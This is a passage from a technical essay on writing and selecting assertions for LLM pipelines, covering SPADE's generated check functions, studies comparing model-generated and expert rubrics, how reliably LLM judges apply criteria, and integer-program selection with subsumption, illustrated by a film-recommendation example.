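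The criteria behind those instructions are still worth keeping, because a different model may not behave the same way. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama 3. After an update, success fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the proportion for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to meet an unstated requirement for skimmable outputs. Assertions taken only from the current prompt will not cover unstated requirements, which are more likely than stated ones to break in an update.

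Adding every requirement to the prompt creates a different problem, because models meet requirements less often when a prompt contains many of them. The models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 together, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted, such as a demand for skimmable product descriptions and other formatting instructions. Others failed without any obvious conflict. The success rate for using analogies and examples fell by 81.3% on GPT-4o. These models are old, but the 2026 essay test with up to 160 rules suggests that newer ones also have a limit.

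The researchers then let an optimiser choose which requirements to state. It tried different subsets and measured the outputs against all 20 requirements, including those it had left out. Starting from prompts with 19 requirements, it dropped about half of them, cut the prompts' length by 41–45% and improved the average success rate by 3.8%.

Criteria extracted from one of these shorter prompts would omit the dropped requirements, which the outputs still have to meet. This supports the SPADE paper's argument that developers can delete an instruction and still expect the behaviour. A team therefore needs to keep its list of criteria separately from the prompt. The team can recover deleted requirements from old versions of the prompt, but it has to find those that nobody wrote down in other ways, such as from failures in real use or while grading outputs.

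### Comparing generated criteria with experts' criteria

Studies from 2026 that compare generated criteria with criteria written by people mostly deal with single requests to a chatbot. A pipeline prompt usually contains more explicit instructions than a chatbot request, so models may do better on pipelines than they did in these studies.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) contains 1,147 requests, each with two responses and a human preference between them. People wrote yes-or-no criteria for every request without seeing the responses. An LLM judge then chose the better response using no criteria, criteria it had generated itself, or the human criteria; guessing would be right half the time.

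| Judge | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

All seven judges scored 22 to 28 percentage points higher with human criteria than with generated ones. The judges could evidently apply good criteria but had trouble producing them. Generating more lists didn't help. GPT-4o mini was slightly less accurate with 32 lists than with four. Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, reached 75.4% with only two human criteria per request.

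In one request, the user asks what "120000 for 30 year" will be in savings but gives no interest rate. The human criteria require the response to identify the missing rate and ask for it. The generated criteria check the arithmetic, so a response that assumes a rate of 3% passes and one that asks for the rate fails.

The gap is probably smaller on ordinary outputs, because Zhang and colleagues chose difficult cases, including many in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. When they compared the lists directly, five generation methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched no human one. The researchers call the unmatched criteria hallucinations, which seems harsh, since a reasonable criterion may not be on a short list of essentials.

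More elaborate procedures have brought modest improvements. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) ranked responses from eight models by generated criteria and again by experts' criteria, then measured the rank correlation between the two, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Over four benchmarks, its method averaged 0.428, compared with 0.393 for the best alternative. On RubricBench's pairs, the method agreed with the human preference 59.8% of the time, even though the paper counted only pairs with a clear difference in score.

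The method starts with five draft lists and then adds and removes criteria. Tkachenko and colleagues report the correlation after each step of the first round:

| Step | Correlation | Criteria per task |
|---|---|---|
| choose the best draft | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| add criteria from the other drafts | 0.362 | 23.9 |
| add requirements from the prompt that the list lacks | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| write deliberately weak responses and add criteria for their defects | 0.388 | 28.3 |
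| write responses that pass every criterion and add what they omit | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| remove misleading criteria | 0.408 | 26.7 |

Rereading the prompt added fewer than one criterion per task and didn't improve the correlation, probably because the drafts already covered nearly everything in the prompt. Most of the improvement came from examining responses. The steps always ran in the same order, so the table can't show how much rereading would have helped a poorer draft.

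Other researchers also give the generator more than the request. In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn that criteria based on a request alone are often generic or don't reflect real outputs. They add a reference response and merge lists of criteria from several models. Merging makes sense because a study discussed in Chen and colleagues' survey found that criteria are consistent within one model but differ considerably between models. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) supplied examples of human criteria. Simple examples helped only a little, but examples from similar requests brought the generated criteria closer to the human ones.

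Criteria worded more like an expert's may not be more useful, though. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 105 health questions with criteria written by physicians. Three models, including Claude Opus 5, generated their own criteria. The generated and physician-written lists had an F1 of around 0.5 by one measure of similarity, but as little as 0.1 when a match required one criterion to logically imply the other.

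The researchers then had GPT-5.6 Terra edit its own answers, as lightly as possible, until they met every generated criterion. If the two lists captured the same qualities, the edited answers should also have met many more of the physicians' criteria. With Opus 5's list, the answers gained only 11% of the physicians' criteria they had previously failed. With the other two models' lists, the gain was not reliably above zero.

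Edits in the opposite direction had a much larger effect. When the model changed answers to fail every generated criterion, the answers also failed 55–70% of the expert criteria they had previously met. Generated criteria may therefore be better for detecting when outputs get worse than for defining a good output. But the edits were drastic, cutting the answers to 42% of their original length on average, and a smaller decline would be harder to detect.

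Reading a list of criteria is also a poor way to judge its quality, at least for models. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) took lists from three benchmarks and added a plausible but harmful criterion to each. They then asked a model to pick the better list, either by reading both versions or by comparing responses written to satisfy each one. On the health benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose correctly 40% of the time from the text and 91% from the responses. On the other two, accuracy rose from 72% to 84% and from 38% to 73%.

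## Turning a criterion into a function that returns true or false

SPADE turns criteria into code by sending them back to GPT-4 with a request for Python functions. The request contains the prompt template, one sample input with the pipeline's response, and the list of criteria. Each function must accept the input data, the finished prompt and the response as arguments.

GPT-4 can write the function in ordinary code or have it call `ask_llm` to question an LLM judge. The judge also receives the finished prompt, which includes the user's data, so it can compare a film note with the user's viewing history. Calls to a judge cost money, so the request to GPT-4 lets one function cover two similar criteria, but this makes failures harder to interpret. For example, Shankar and colleagues print a function that uses the judge to check whether a code review is "concise and clear", and a result of false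 doesn't show which quality is missing.

The request includes an instruction for GPT-4 to write several functions for any ambiguous criterion, because GPT-4 can't determine which meaning the developer intended.

### Three versions of "concise"

Shankar and colleagues use conciseness as their example. GPT-4 might limit the response to three sentences, limit it to 25 words, or put the question to a judge:

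```python
import re

def concise_by_sentences(example, prompt, response):
    parts = re.split(r"[.!?]", response)
    return len([p for p in parts if p.strip()]) <= 3

def concise_by_words(example, prompt, response):
    return len(response.split()) <= 25

def concise_by_judge(example, prompt, response):
    return ask_llm(prompt, response, "Is the response concise?")
```

The three functions disagree about each of the following notes. The judge's verdicts are only what one would expect from a sensible reader.

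| Note | Three sentences | 25 words | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. "If you enjoyed Arrival, Interstellar is another science-fiction film that builds to an emotional twist. It shares that film's interest in time and won an Oscar for its visual effects." | true | false | true |
| B. "You liked Arrival. Try Interstellar. It's science fiction too. It won an Oscar." | false | true | true |
| C. "You will love this film because it is a film you will love." | true | true | false |

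Note A has 30 words, well under the developer's later limit of 100. Note B has only 13 words but four sentences. Note C is short, but half of it is repetition. The sentence check also wrongly counts the full stop in "Dr. Strangelove" as the end of a sentence.

A set with all three functions would fail all three notes, including A and B, which seem fine. The functions are competing interpretations of one criterion, and a developer would normally want to keep only one. SPADE generates them all, then uses labelled outputs to discard the bad ones.

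### Choosing between code and a judge

Code suits criteria that depend on the exact form of the text, such as its format, a count, or a required or banned phrase, while a judge is better for criteria that an output can meet with many different wordings.

| Criterion | Check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| the note begins with "You might like" | code | the wording is fixed |
| the note has no more than 100 words | code | a program can count exactly |
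| the output is valid JSON, a standard data format | code | a parser either accepts it or doesn't |
| the note has a friendly tone | judge | no list of words defines friendliness |
| the note is relevant to the user's interests | judge | the check has to relate two texts by meaning |
| the shared cast members are correct | either | code works if the data contain full cast lists |

Checking accuracy usually requires a judge, but if the prompt doesn't list the cast of every film the user has watched, the judge has to rely on its own knowledge of films.

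Judges can also attempt the criteria in the first three rows, but there is little reason to use them. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on individual criteria for responses to chat instructions. GPT-4o judged 68.7% of quantity limits and 61.3% of ordering requirements correctly. The smaller reasoning model o3-mini reached 88.6% and 89.3%, but a word count in Python is exact and takes almost no compute.

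### A genre check that fails good notes

The fifth version of the film prompt requires the note to mention the film's genre. GPT-4 wrote a check in plain code, which looks like this with shorter names:

```python
def mentions_genre(example, prompt, response):
    genre = example.get("movie_genre", "").lower()
    return genre in response.lower()
```

The function searches the note for the genre given in the input data. If the genre is "science fiction" and the note recommends "a sci-fi classic", the function returns false, even though the note meets the prompt's requirement. Note A in the earlier table would also fail, because it has a hyphen in "science-fiction".

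The function can also pass bad notes. A note that wrongly tells the user "this isn't science fiction" passes because it contains the words the function searches for. If the data have no field called `movie_genre`, the function searches for an empty string. Python treats an empty string as part of every string, so every note passes. This could easily happen in the film pipeline, where the template has a general {movie_info} placeholder and none for the genre.

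A developer could add a list of synonyms, or use a judge to check whether the note names the genre in any wording. The list costs less to run and is more predictable, but someone has to think of "sci-fi" in advance. The judge would accept "sci-fi" without a list, but it would also have to classify phrases like "a space adventure", and the developer may disagree with the result.

### Other faults in generated functions

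Many chatbot prompts in SPADE's public release included an instruction to avoid subjects unrelated to the user's question. For criteria such as "avoid unrelated ideas", GPT-4 wrote functions that searched the response for the word "unrelated", or for phrases like "I'm sorry, I did not find anything related". An off-topic response would pass unless it contained one of these phrases, so this criterion calls for an LLM judge instead of code.

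GPT-4 did better with more specific exclusions, such as the instruction not to mention a database, where the function can search for a definite name.

Some generated functions set conditions that no real output met, such as an exact phrase with specific capitalization, and others crashed. One check for the code-review pipeline reads the title of the proposed change with `example["title"]`, which causes an error if the data have no such field. SPADE counts an error as a failed output, so this check fails every output when the field is missing, whereas the genre check passes every output when its field is missing.

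When Shankar and colleagues kept every candidate function, every good output in their tests failed at least one of them, so the false failure rate (FFR) was 100%. Of 416 candidates for nine pipelines, 181 (44%) individually failed more than a quarter of the good outputs. GPT-4 wrote these functions in about January 2024. Current models write much better code, but coding skill doesn't determine what a particular developer means by "concise".

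Reading the code does not reliably reveal these faults. Shankar and colleagues note that even experienced developers may need to see a function's results on many outputs, especially if it uses a judge. A function that fails every output is almost certainly broken. One that passes every output may also be broken, or the sample may not contain the fault it checks for. The developer can tell which by writing a note with that fault and running the function on it.

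### How reliably judges apply a criterion

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 judges on 2,458 yes-or-no criteria that people had also checked. The judged outputs were research reports and records of coding agents at work. The scores below are balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met criteria that the judge marks as met and the share of unmet criteria that it marks as unmet. Guessing would score 50%.

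| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Human annotators (average) | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best judges were about as accurate as the people. Qwen3.5-9B was far better on research reports than Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model of similar size, so an old result for a small model is weak evidence of how a new one will perform. The coding records averaged about 49,000 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 7,000 for the reports. A film note is much shorter than either, which should make it easier to check. However, Peng and colleagues had removed ambiguous and subjective criteria, and a developer's own list may contain many of those.

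To keep only disputed criteria, Pan and colleagues discarded every criterion on which four judges agreed in a first pass. They then divided the rest into easy and hard ones. On the easy criteria, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a balanced accuracy of 65% and GPT-4o 84%. On the hard ones, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both fell to about 56%, while Gemini 3 Pro reached 83%. Models also supplied the reference answers, and people agreed with only 85% of a sample of them, so some judgments counted as errors may be correct.

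People also disagree about whether a criterion is met. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for software specifications, two reviewers gave the same verdict on 89.6% of 852 criterion checks, and a single LLM verdict matched a reviewer's 89.9% of the time. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports 89.3% agreement between human labels and GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model. A judge can hardly agree with people more often than this if the criterion can be read in two ways.

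Yes-or-no questions help limit disagreement. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), agreement between people and three leading judges was 0.72 to 0.76 with yes-or-no grades, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It was only 0.53 to 0.57 with a third, intermediate grade, partly because more grades allow more ways to disagree.

The direction of a judge's errors affects the FFR. Peng and colleagues found that judges sometimes accepted partial evidence, which lets bad outputs through, and sometimes added requirements that weren't in the criterion, which fails good ones. On coding records, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as compulsory. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) also found judges stricter than human experts. When the experts considered a criterion unmet, the judges agreed 89–98% of the time, but the judges often marked criteria as unmet that the experts considered met.

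Even small error rates add up across a set of judges. If ten judges each wrongly fail 5% of good notes, and their errors are independent, about 40% of good notes will be failed by at least one judge.

Some of the errors are avoidable. Pan and colleagues raised GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy from 63% to 82% by giving it one criterion at a time and having it write a rationale before its verdict. Peng and colleagues found that a majority vote over three to five runs of the same judge also helped, especially on coding records. More votes added little, because voting can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

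### Reversing and rewording the criterion

A judge that applies a criterion should change its verdict when the criterion is reversed. In September 2026, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues tested this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* with 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of health questions with criteria written by clinicians. Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B answered the questions, and Mistral 7B rewrote each criterion to mean the opposite. The judge assessed each answer against both versions. Its verdict reversed for only 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of Llama's.

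Both figures are for the same judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 65% on Pan and colleagues' easy criteria. Most of the unchanged verdicts were "not met" both times, and these made up 82.4% of all pairs for Gemma and 64.7% for Llama. Some of them may be correct, because an opposite isn't always an exact negation. For example, a note that never mentions awards fails both "the note praises the film's awards" and "the note criticises the film's awards".

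Another of their experiments avoids this problem by keeping the criterion fixed and changing the answer. Mistral wrote one answer to meet each criterion and one to violate it. The judge got both answers right in only 37.7% of the 493 pairs and both wrong in 17.8%. Mistral may have written some answers badly, despite a manual check, but the result still suggests that this judge is too unreliable to check these criteria.

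Bagaria and colleagues used a single small judge from 2024 in their reversal test, so the test can't support their claim that the problem "is not a model capacity limitation". Nobody appears to have repeated the test with a stronger judge.

*Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (Han and Kim, November 2026), the closest test of newer judges, changes the wording of a criterion but keeps its meaning. The researchers wrote each of 12 criteria for emotional-support conversations as a positive statement, a negative statement, a condition and a rule with an exception. The positive and negative versions meant the same thing, as did the condition and the rule with an exception. Six low-cost models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.4 nano, gave different verdicts on equivalent versions in 11–15% of cases. Claude Opus 5.5, which the researchers ran for comparison on short constructed dialogues, did so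 in at most 3.5%.

This is encouraging for strong judges, but it doesn't show that they are accurate, since a judge that always answered "met" would also be perfectly consistent. The study had no human labels. Claude also wrote all the test materials, which may have given the Claude models an advantage.

Negative wording can mislead a judge. One Korean criterion in the study was that the counsellor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counsellor had summarised, then wrongly marked the criterion as violated. Han and Kim recommend positive wording where possible, at least in Korean.

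Developers who compare two wordings should first run the same wording twice. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), rewriting a safety policy changed 7–9% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts, but 6.8% changed even without a rewrite.

### What a failed assertion triggers

When an assertion fails, the pipeline can generate the output again, block it, or record the failure in a report. There seems to be no study of how high the FFR can acceptably be for each use, but some arithmetic gives a rough idea.

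A fairly high FFR is acceptable when a failure triggers a retry, because a false failure adds only another call to the model and a short delay. Suppose a set fails one good note in six, as in the ten-note example, and the pipeline allows two retries. If every attempt produces a good note and the failures are independent, the retries add about 19% to the number of calls, and only one note in 216 fails all three times. In practice, the failures may not be independent, because a model that wrote "sci-fi" the first time will probably write it again and fail the genre check again. A retry can also make a note worse, for instance if the model leaves out the film's awards to meet a 25-word limit.

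Blocking requires a much lower FFR, because the user receives no note or a generic replacement. In the earlier example, with 20 bad notes in 2,000, the set fails 22 good notes for every bad one it catches. Blocking every note that fails makes sense only if a bad note does more than 22 times as much harm as a good note does good. That may be true of a note that cites the user's ethnicity, but is unlikely to be true of one that is ten words too long. The developer can therefore block notes that fail the ethnicity check and only log those that fail the length check.

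How low the FFR must be depends on how people use the report. If someone reads every failed note, it has to be low. A team that only tracks the overall failure rate can tolerate more false failures if the FFR is steady, but a high FFR makes real changes harder to see. With an FFR of one in six and a coverage of 0.75, an increase in bad notes from 1% to 2% raises the overall failure rate only from 17.3% to 17.8%. With an FFR of 1% and the same coverage, the overall rate would rise from 1.7% to 2.5%.

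## Choosing a small set of assertions

GPT-4 wrote 416 candidate assertions for SPADE's nine test pipelines. Together they fail every good output, so SPADE's second stage selects a subset. A small set is also cheaper to run and easier to monitor. Long prompt histories add redundant candidates because developers often revise the same instruction several times. Shankar and colleagues found ten assertions about the lecture's central thesis alone for a lecture-summarising pipeline with 14 prompt versions.

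### Why filtering one at a time fails

The simplest way to choose is to measure each candidate's false failure rate (FFR) on labelled outputs and discard those above a limit. But an output passes the set only if it passes every assertion, so false failures add up across assertions. Twenty assertions that each wrongly fail 2% of good outputs would together fail about 33% of them (1 − 0.98²⁰) if their errors were independent.

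Independence is an assumption. For any set S and a further assertion f, Shankar and colleagues give two limits that hold without it:

```
max(FFR(S), FFR(f))  ≤  FFR(S plus f)  ≤  FFR(S) + FFR(f)
```

By these limits, the 20 assertions together fail at least 2% of good outputs (if they all fail the same ones) and at most 40% (if no two fail the same one). LLM judges' errors tend to overlap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine LLM judges assessed the same 1,000 items and were all wrong on 51 of them. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. But the assertions in a set check different things, while those judges all answered the same question, so the assertions' errors probably overlap less. To find the combined rate, a developer has to run the whole set on labelled outputs.

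A stricter limit on each assertion doesn't help much. A developer could guarantee a combined FFR of at most 25% for 20 assertions by limiting each one to 1.25%. But in a sample with 50 good outputs, a single false failure gives an assertion an FFR of 2%. The filter would therefore keep only assertions with no false failures, and it would remove some that catch faults no other assertion catches.

### Selection as an integer program

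SPADE selects the smallest set of assertions that together have coverage of at least α and an FFR of at most τ. Shankar and colleagues set α to 0.6 and τ to 0.25 in their tests. These thresholds are lenient, since a set that meets them can miss 40% of bad outputs and fail 25% of good ones.

They write the problem as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which the unknowns must be whole numbers. Here every unknown is 0 or 1. The developer first runs all the candidates on the labelled outputs and records failᵢⱼ = 1 if assertion j fails output i, and 0 if it passes. The unknowns are:

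```
xⱼ = 1 if the set includes assertion j
uᵢ = 1 if bad output i counts as caught
zᵢ = 1 if good output i counts as a false failure
```

In a slightly condensed form, the program is:

```
minimise    Σⱼ xⱼ

subject to  uᵢ ≤ Σⱼ failᵢⱼ × xⱼ     for every bad output i
            Σᵢ uᵢ ≥ α × (number of bad outputs)

            zᵢ ≥ failᵢⱼ × xⱼ        for every good output i
                                    and every assertion j
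            Σᵢ zᵢ ≤ τ × (number of good outputs)
```

The first condition counts a bad output as caught only if at least one selected assertion fails it, and the second requires that enough bad outputs be caught. The third forces zᵢ to be 1 if any selected assertion fails good output i, and the fourth limits how many good outputs can fail. If three selected assertions fail the same good output, zᵢ is still 1, so the program accounts for overlapping errors that a filter on individual assertions can't detect.

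This problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with its size. Shankar and colleagues derive this from set cover, the NP-hard problem of finding the fewest sets, from a given collection, that together contain every element. They treat each element as a bad output and each set as an assertion that fails exactly the outputs in it, then add one good output that every assertion passes. With α = 1 and τ = 0, the smallest acceptable set of assertions is then the smallest set cover, so a fast general method for choosing assertions would also solve set cover quickly.

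The problem's hardness doesn't matter in practice at this scale. The largest pipeline tested had 106 candidates, and therefore about 8 × 10³¹ possible subsets, but a solver can rule out huge numbers of them at once. CBC, the open-source solver that SPADE uses, took between 0.1 and 0.7 seconds per pipeline.

### Five assertions and ten notes

Suppose the developer of the film pipeline has labelled four bad notes, b1 to b4, and six good ones, g1 to g6, and has five candidate assertions.

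| Assertion | Bad notes it fails | Good notes it fails | FFR on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: word limit | b1, b2 | none | 0 |
| B: judged concise | b1 | none | 0 |
| C: names the genre | b3 | g1 | 0.17 |
| D: no sensitive attributes | none | none | 0 |
| E: mentions awards | b4 | g2 | 0.17 |

Perhaps g1 says "sci-fi" where assertion C searches for "science fiction", and g2 recommends a film that has never won anything.

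With a limit of 0.25 on each assertion, the filter keeps all five. Together they catch every bad note, but they also fail g1 and g2, so the FFR is 2/6, or 0.33. Dividing the limit by five, to 0.05 each, would leave A, B and D. Their FFR is 0, but they catch only b1 and b2, so their coverage is 0.5, below α.

In the integer program, α = 0.6 requires the set to catch at least three of the four bad notes, and τ = 0.25 allows it to fail at most one of the six good notes. No single assertion catches three bad notes. A and C together catch b1, b2 and b3 and fail only g1, for a coverage of 0.75 and an FFR of 0.17. A and E together catch b1, b2 and b4 and fail only g2, so their coverage and FFR are the same. Every other pair catches at most two bad notes. The solver therefore returns either {A, C} or {A, E}, which are tied under the program's criteria.

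Neither set contains D, which would make either set larger without changing its coverage or FFR on these ten notes. Yet D checks for the fault that the developer would probably least want a user to see. That fault doesn't appear in the sample because SPADE's labelled outputs come from the final prompt, which forbids it. An instruction that works well therefore leaves little evidence in the sample for the assertion that backs it up.

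Adding a handwritten bad note to the sample does not guarantee that the program will choose the assertion that catches it. Suppose a new note, b5, cites the user's ethnicity and only D fails it. {A, C} and {A, E} are still acceptable because each catches three of the five bad notes, exactly the required 0.6. {A, D} is now acceptable too, and it fails no good notes, but the program treats all three pairs as equal because it minimises only the number of assertions. The program must include D if the developer also raises α to 0.8. Coverage gives every bad output the same weight, whether it cites the user's ethnicity or runs ten words over the limit.

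Raising α can also leave the program without a solution. On the original ten notes, any α above 0.75 requires a set that catches all four bad ones. Any such set must include A, C and E, which together have an FFR of 0.33, above the limit. Shankar and colleagues suggest adjusting the thresholds until a solution exists. In this example it would be better to repair C so that it accepts "sci-fi", because C would then pass g1 and {A, C, E} would catch all four bad notes with an FFR of 0.17.

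### Subsumption

To keep assertions like D, a developer could sample and label more outputs until each assertion had failed a few of them. Shankar and colleagues decided this would take too much money and manual work. They instead ask whether an assertion could catch anything that the selected ones miss, even if no output in the sample shows it.

One assertion *subsumes* another if every output that passes the first also passes the second. The second is then redundant in any set that includes the first. In Shankar and colleagues' example, a function that checks that an output is a JSON list with at least two elements subsumes one that checks only that it is a JSON list. In the film pipeline, a limit of 100 words subsumes a limit of 150.

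The stricter assertion always subsumes the looser one, which can be confusing when the assertions search for words. Although a longer list of words looks more thorough, a function that accepts only "Oscar" subsumes one that accepts "Oscar" or "award" because the shorter list fails more notes.

Systems that remove redundant criteria don't always account for this direction. The filter in *CriterAlign* (2026), a method for judging which of two pieces of code people would prefer, is instructed to compare each new criterion with those already accepted and treat it as redundant if it is narrower or broader than one of them. This may do little harm when the criteria only inform a preference. For pass-or-fail checks, accepting a 150-word limit first could cause the filter to reject the 100-word limit that the developer wanted.

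Papers also differ somewhat on whether to remove every assertion that another one subsumes. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) generally treat a subsumed criterion as redundant, but they would keep "valid JSON" alongside "has required keys" because the two measure different things, even though an output can't have the keys without being valid JSON. SPADE would drop the check for valid JSON. Dropping it doesn't change which outputs pass the set, but it makes a failure harder to diagnose, since the remaining check returns false for both a missing key and a missing bracket.

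### Finding the relations

Software could in principle work out subsumption between plain Python functions from their code. That isn't feasible for functions that call a judge, so SPADE uses GPT-4. A single request lists all the assertions for a pipeline and tells GPT-4 to identify every pair in which one implies the other. Two assertions that check the same thing imply each other, so GPT-4 has to list that pair in both directions. A second request converts the answer into a list that a program can read.

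SPADE then uses the labelled outputs to reject wrong answers. If any output passes assertion f and fails assertion g, f can't subsume g, and SPADE discards the relation. It also skips every pair in which either assertion has an FFR of τ or more on its own. Finally, it uses the fact that if f subsumes g and g subsumes h, then f subsumes h.

In the worked case, b2 passes B and fails A, so B doesn't subsume A. In the other direction, A fails the only note that B fails, so the sample contains no counterexample to the claim that A subsumes B. If GPT-4 proposes that claim, SPADE accepts it. But the claim is false in general, because a note outside these ten could be within the word limit without being concise.

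This weakness is greatest for the assertions that subsumption is supposed to protect. D fails none of the labelled notes in the sample, so they can't be used to disprove a claim that another assertion subsumes it. If GPT-4 wrongly stated that A subsumes D, SPADE could drop D permanently.

Asking an LLM about entailment one pair at a time might give better answers than asking about all the assertions in one request. *Alice* (2026), a benchmark for grading short answers in German, asks about pairs of criteria at different grade levels. Its prompt says that entailment holds only if every student who satisfies the higher criterion "NECESSARILY" satisfies the lower one, gives a positive and a negative example, and asks for a sentence or two of reasoning before the verdict. In the negative example, a student who applies a concept correctly in context need not have mentioned it without context.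 SPADE's prompt has no examples and invites GPT-4 to rely on the functions' names, which may not describe what the code does. Checking pairs separately takes more calls, since the 67 candidates that pass the individual filter in SPADE's largest pipeline form 4,422 ordered pairs.

SPADE also compares assertions only in pairs, although several assertions can jointly subsume another. "At least 50 words" and "at most 100 words" together make "between 50 and 100 words" unnecessary, but neither does so alone. Missing such a relation leaves a redundant assertion in the set, which is a smaller mistake than accepting a false relation, because that can remove the only check for a fault.

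### A tie in the objective

To use the relations, Shankar and colleagues change what the program minimises. Let F′ be the selected set and G the candidates that are neither in F′ nor subsumed by an assertion in it. Coverage must still be at least α and FFR at most τ, but the program now minimises |F′| + |G|, the number of assertions in the two groups combined. Two more kinds of unknown keep count of G:

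```
rⱼ = 1 if a selected assertion subsumes assertion j
sⱼ = 1 if assertion j is neither selected nor subsumed

minimise    Σⱼ xⱼ + Σⱼ sⱼ
```

The intention is to penalise the program for leaving out an assertion that might catch something new. But the penalty for leaving one out is 1, and so is the cost of selecting it. In the worked case, if SPADE accepts that A subsumes B, the totals are:

| Selected set | Left out and not subsumed | \|F′\| + \|G\| | Meets both limits? |
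|---|---|---|---|
| {A, C} | D, E | 2 + 2 = 4 | yes |
| {A, C, D} | E | 3 + 1 = 4 | yes |
| {A, E} | C, D | 2 + 2 = 4 | yes |
| {A, D, E} | C | 3 + 1 = 4 | yes |
| {A, B, C} | D, E | 3 + 2 = 5 | yes |
| {A, C, D, E} | none | 4 + 0 = 4 | no, FFR is 0.33 |

Four sets tie for the best acceptable score, and only two of them include D. Selecting D moves it from G to F′ and leaves the sum unchanged. Adding B raises the total to 5, so the new objective discourages it. The objective also favors selecting an assertion that subsumes others, because those others then leave G. For an assertion with no relations to any other, like D, the outcome depends on how the solver breaks ties.

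Shankar and colleagues write that the new program ensures the inclusion of all assertions that the set doesn't subsume. They report that it left none out in their results, so the solver seems to have broken the ties as intended. But the objective doesn't guarantee this, and a different solver or a new version of the same one could drop D. Giving each assertion in G a weight slightly above 1 would fix the problem. With a weight of 1.1, {A, C} scores 4.2 and {A, C, D} scores 4.1, so the program would select D.

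A developer who already knows that D matters can skip the weighting and add the condition x_D = 1, which forces D into the set. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) does something similar with 329 criteria based on Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how its model should behave. To make grading cheaper, the researchers cut the list to 89, keeping criteria whose scores varied at least as much as those of a yes-or-no criterion that applies to 10% of responses. They also kept every criterion that they used explicitly to steer the model, however little its scores varied. The variation rule alone would remove a check for a fault that occurs once in a thousand notes. Shankar and colleagues mention priorities between types of assertion as future work.

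### Choosing without labelled outputs

A developer with no labelled outputs can't calculate coverage or FFR, so only the subsumption condition remains. The problem is then easy to solve, since the time needed grows only polynomially with the number of assertions. The developer draws each assertion as a point, with an arrow from f to g if f subsumes g. They then sort the points so that every arrow leads from an earlier point to a later one, and select those with no arrows leading into them. At least one selected assertion subsumes each unselected one.

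If two assertions subsume each other, arrows run in both directions between them and the rule selects neither. Shankar and colleagues set this case aside as trivial, but it is common because rewording an instruction easily produces two functions that check the same thing. The developer has to merge such assertions into one point before sorting.

In the worked case, the only arrow leads from A to B, so the method selects A, C, D and E. It keeps D, which the original program dropped. It also keeps both C and E, which together fail a third of the good notes, because the graph doesn't show whether an assertion is wrong. Finding these false failures requires labelled outputs, since subsumption can only remove duplicates.

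Later methods for choosing criteria without labelled outputs have the same limitation. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) derives criteria from pairs of responses with a known preference between them. It then embeds each criterion and builds a small set by adding those that differ most in meaning from the ones already chosen, until another addition brings little or nothing new. This method would probably keep D, since no other criterion in the film example concerns sensitive attributes, but it could also keep a faulty check if the check's wording was unusual.

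*The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) measured how much coverage a poor selection of criteria can lose. The paper's system generated 336 to 478 candidate criteria for each of four legal due-diligence tasks. On average, these pools matched 87.6% of the criteria that experts had written. The system then ranked the candidates without access to the experts' list, and its top 60 matched only 34.9%. A procedure that could see the list, and repeatedly picked the candidate that matched the most remaining criteria, reached the same 87.6% with 60 picks.

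The ranking partly explains the poor result. It scored each candidate by its average similarity to its five nearest neighbours in the pool, on the theory that a requirement the generator keeps repeating is probably important. Near-duplicates therefore all score highly, and the top 60 can contain many versions of the same few requirements. Asking a model to prune the list item by item did no better, lowering the F1 score by 0.098 compared with the unfiltered pool because it removed useful but less common criteria. Karkehabadi and colleagues conclude that a selection method should judge candidates jointly, by what each adds to the set, which is also the reasoning behind SPADE's program. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only four tasks, and models from the same family generated the criteria and decided which ones matched. The gap did appear on all four tasks.

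### The test on nine pipelines

Shankar and colleagues compared three ways of choosing assertions, all with α = 0.6 and τ = 0.25:

- The *individual filter* keeps every assertion whose own FFR is at most τ.
- The *coverage program* minimises the number of assertions.
- The *subsumption program* minimises |F′| + |G|.

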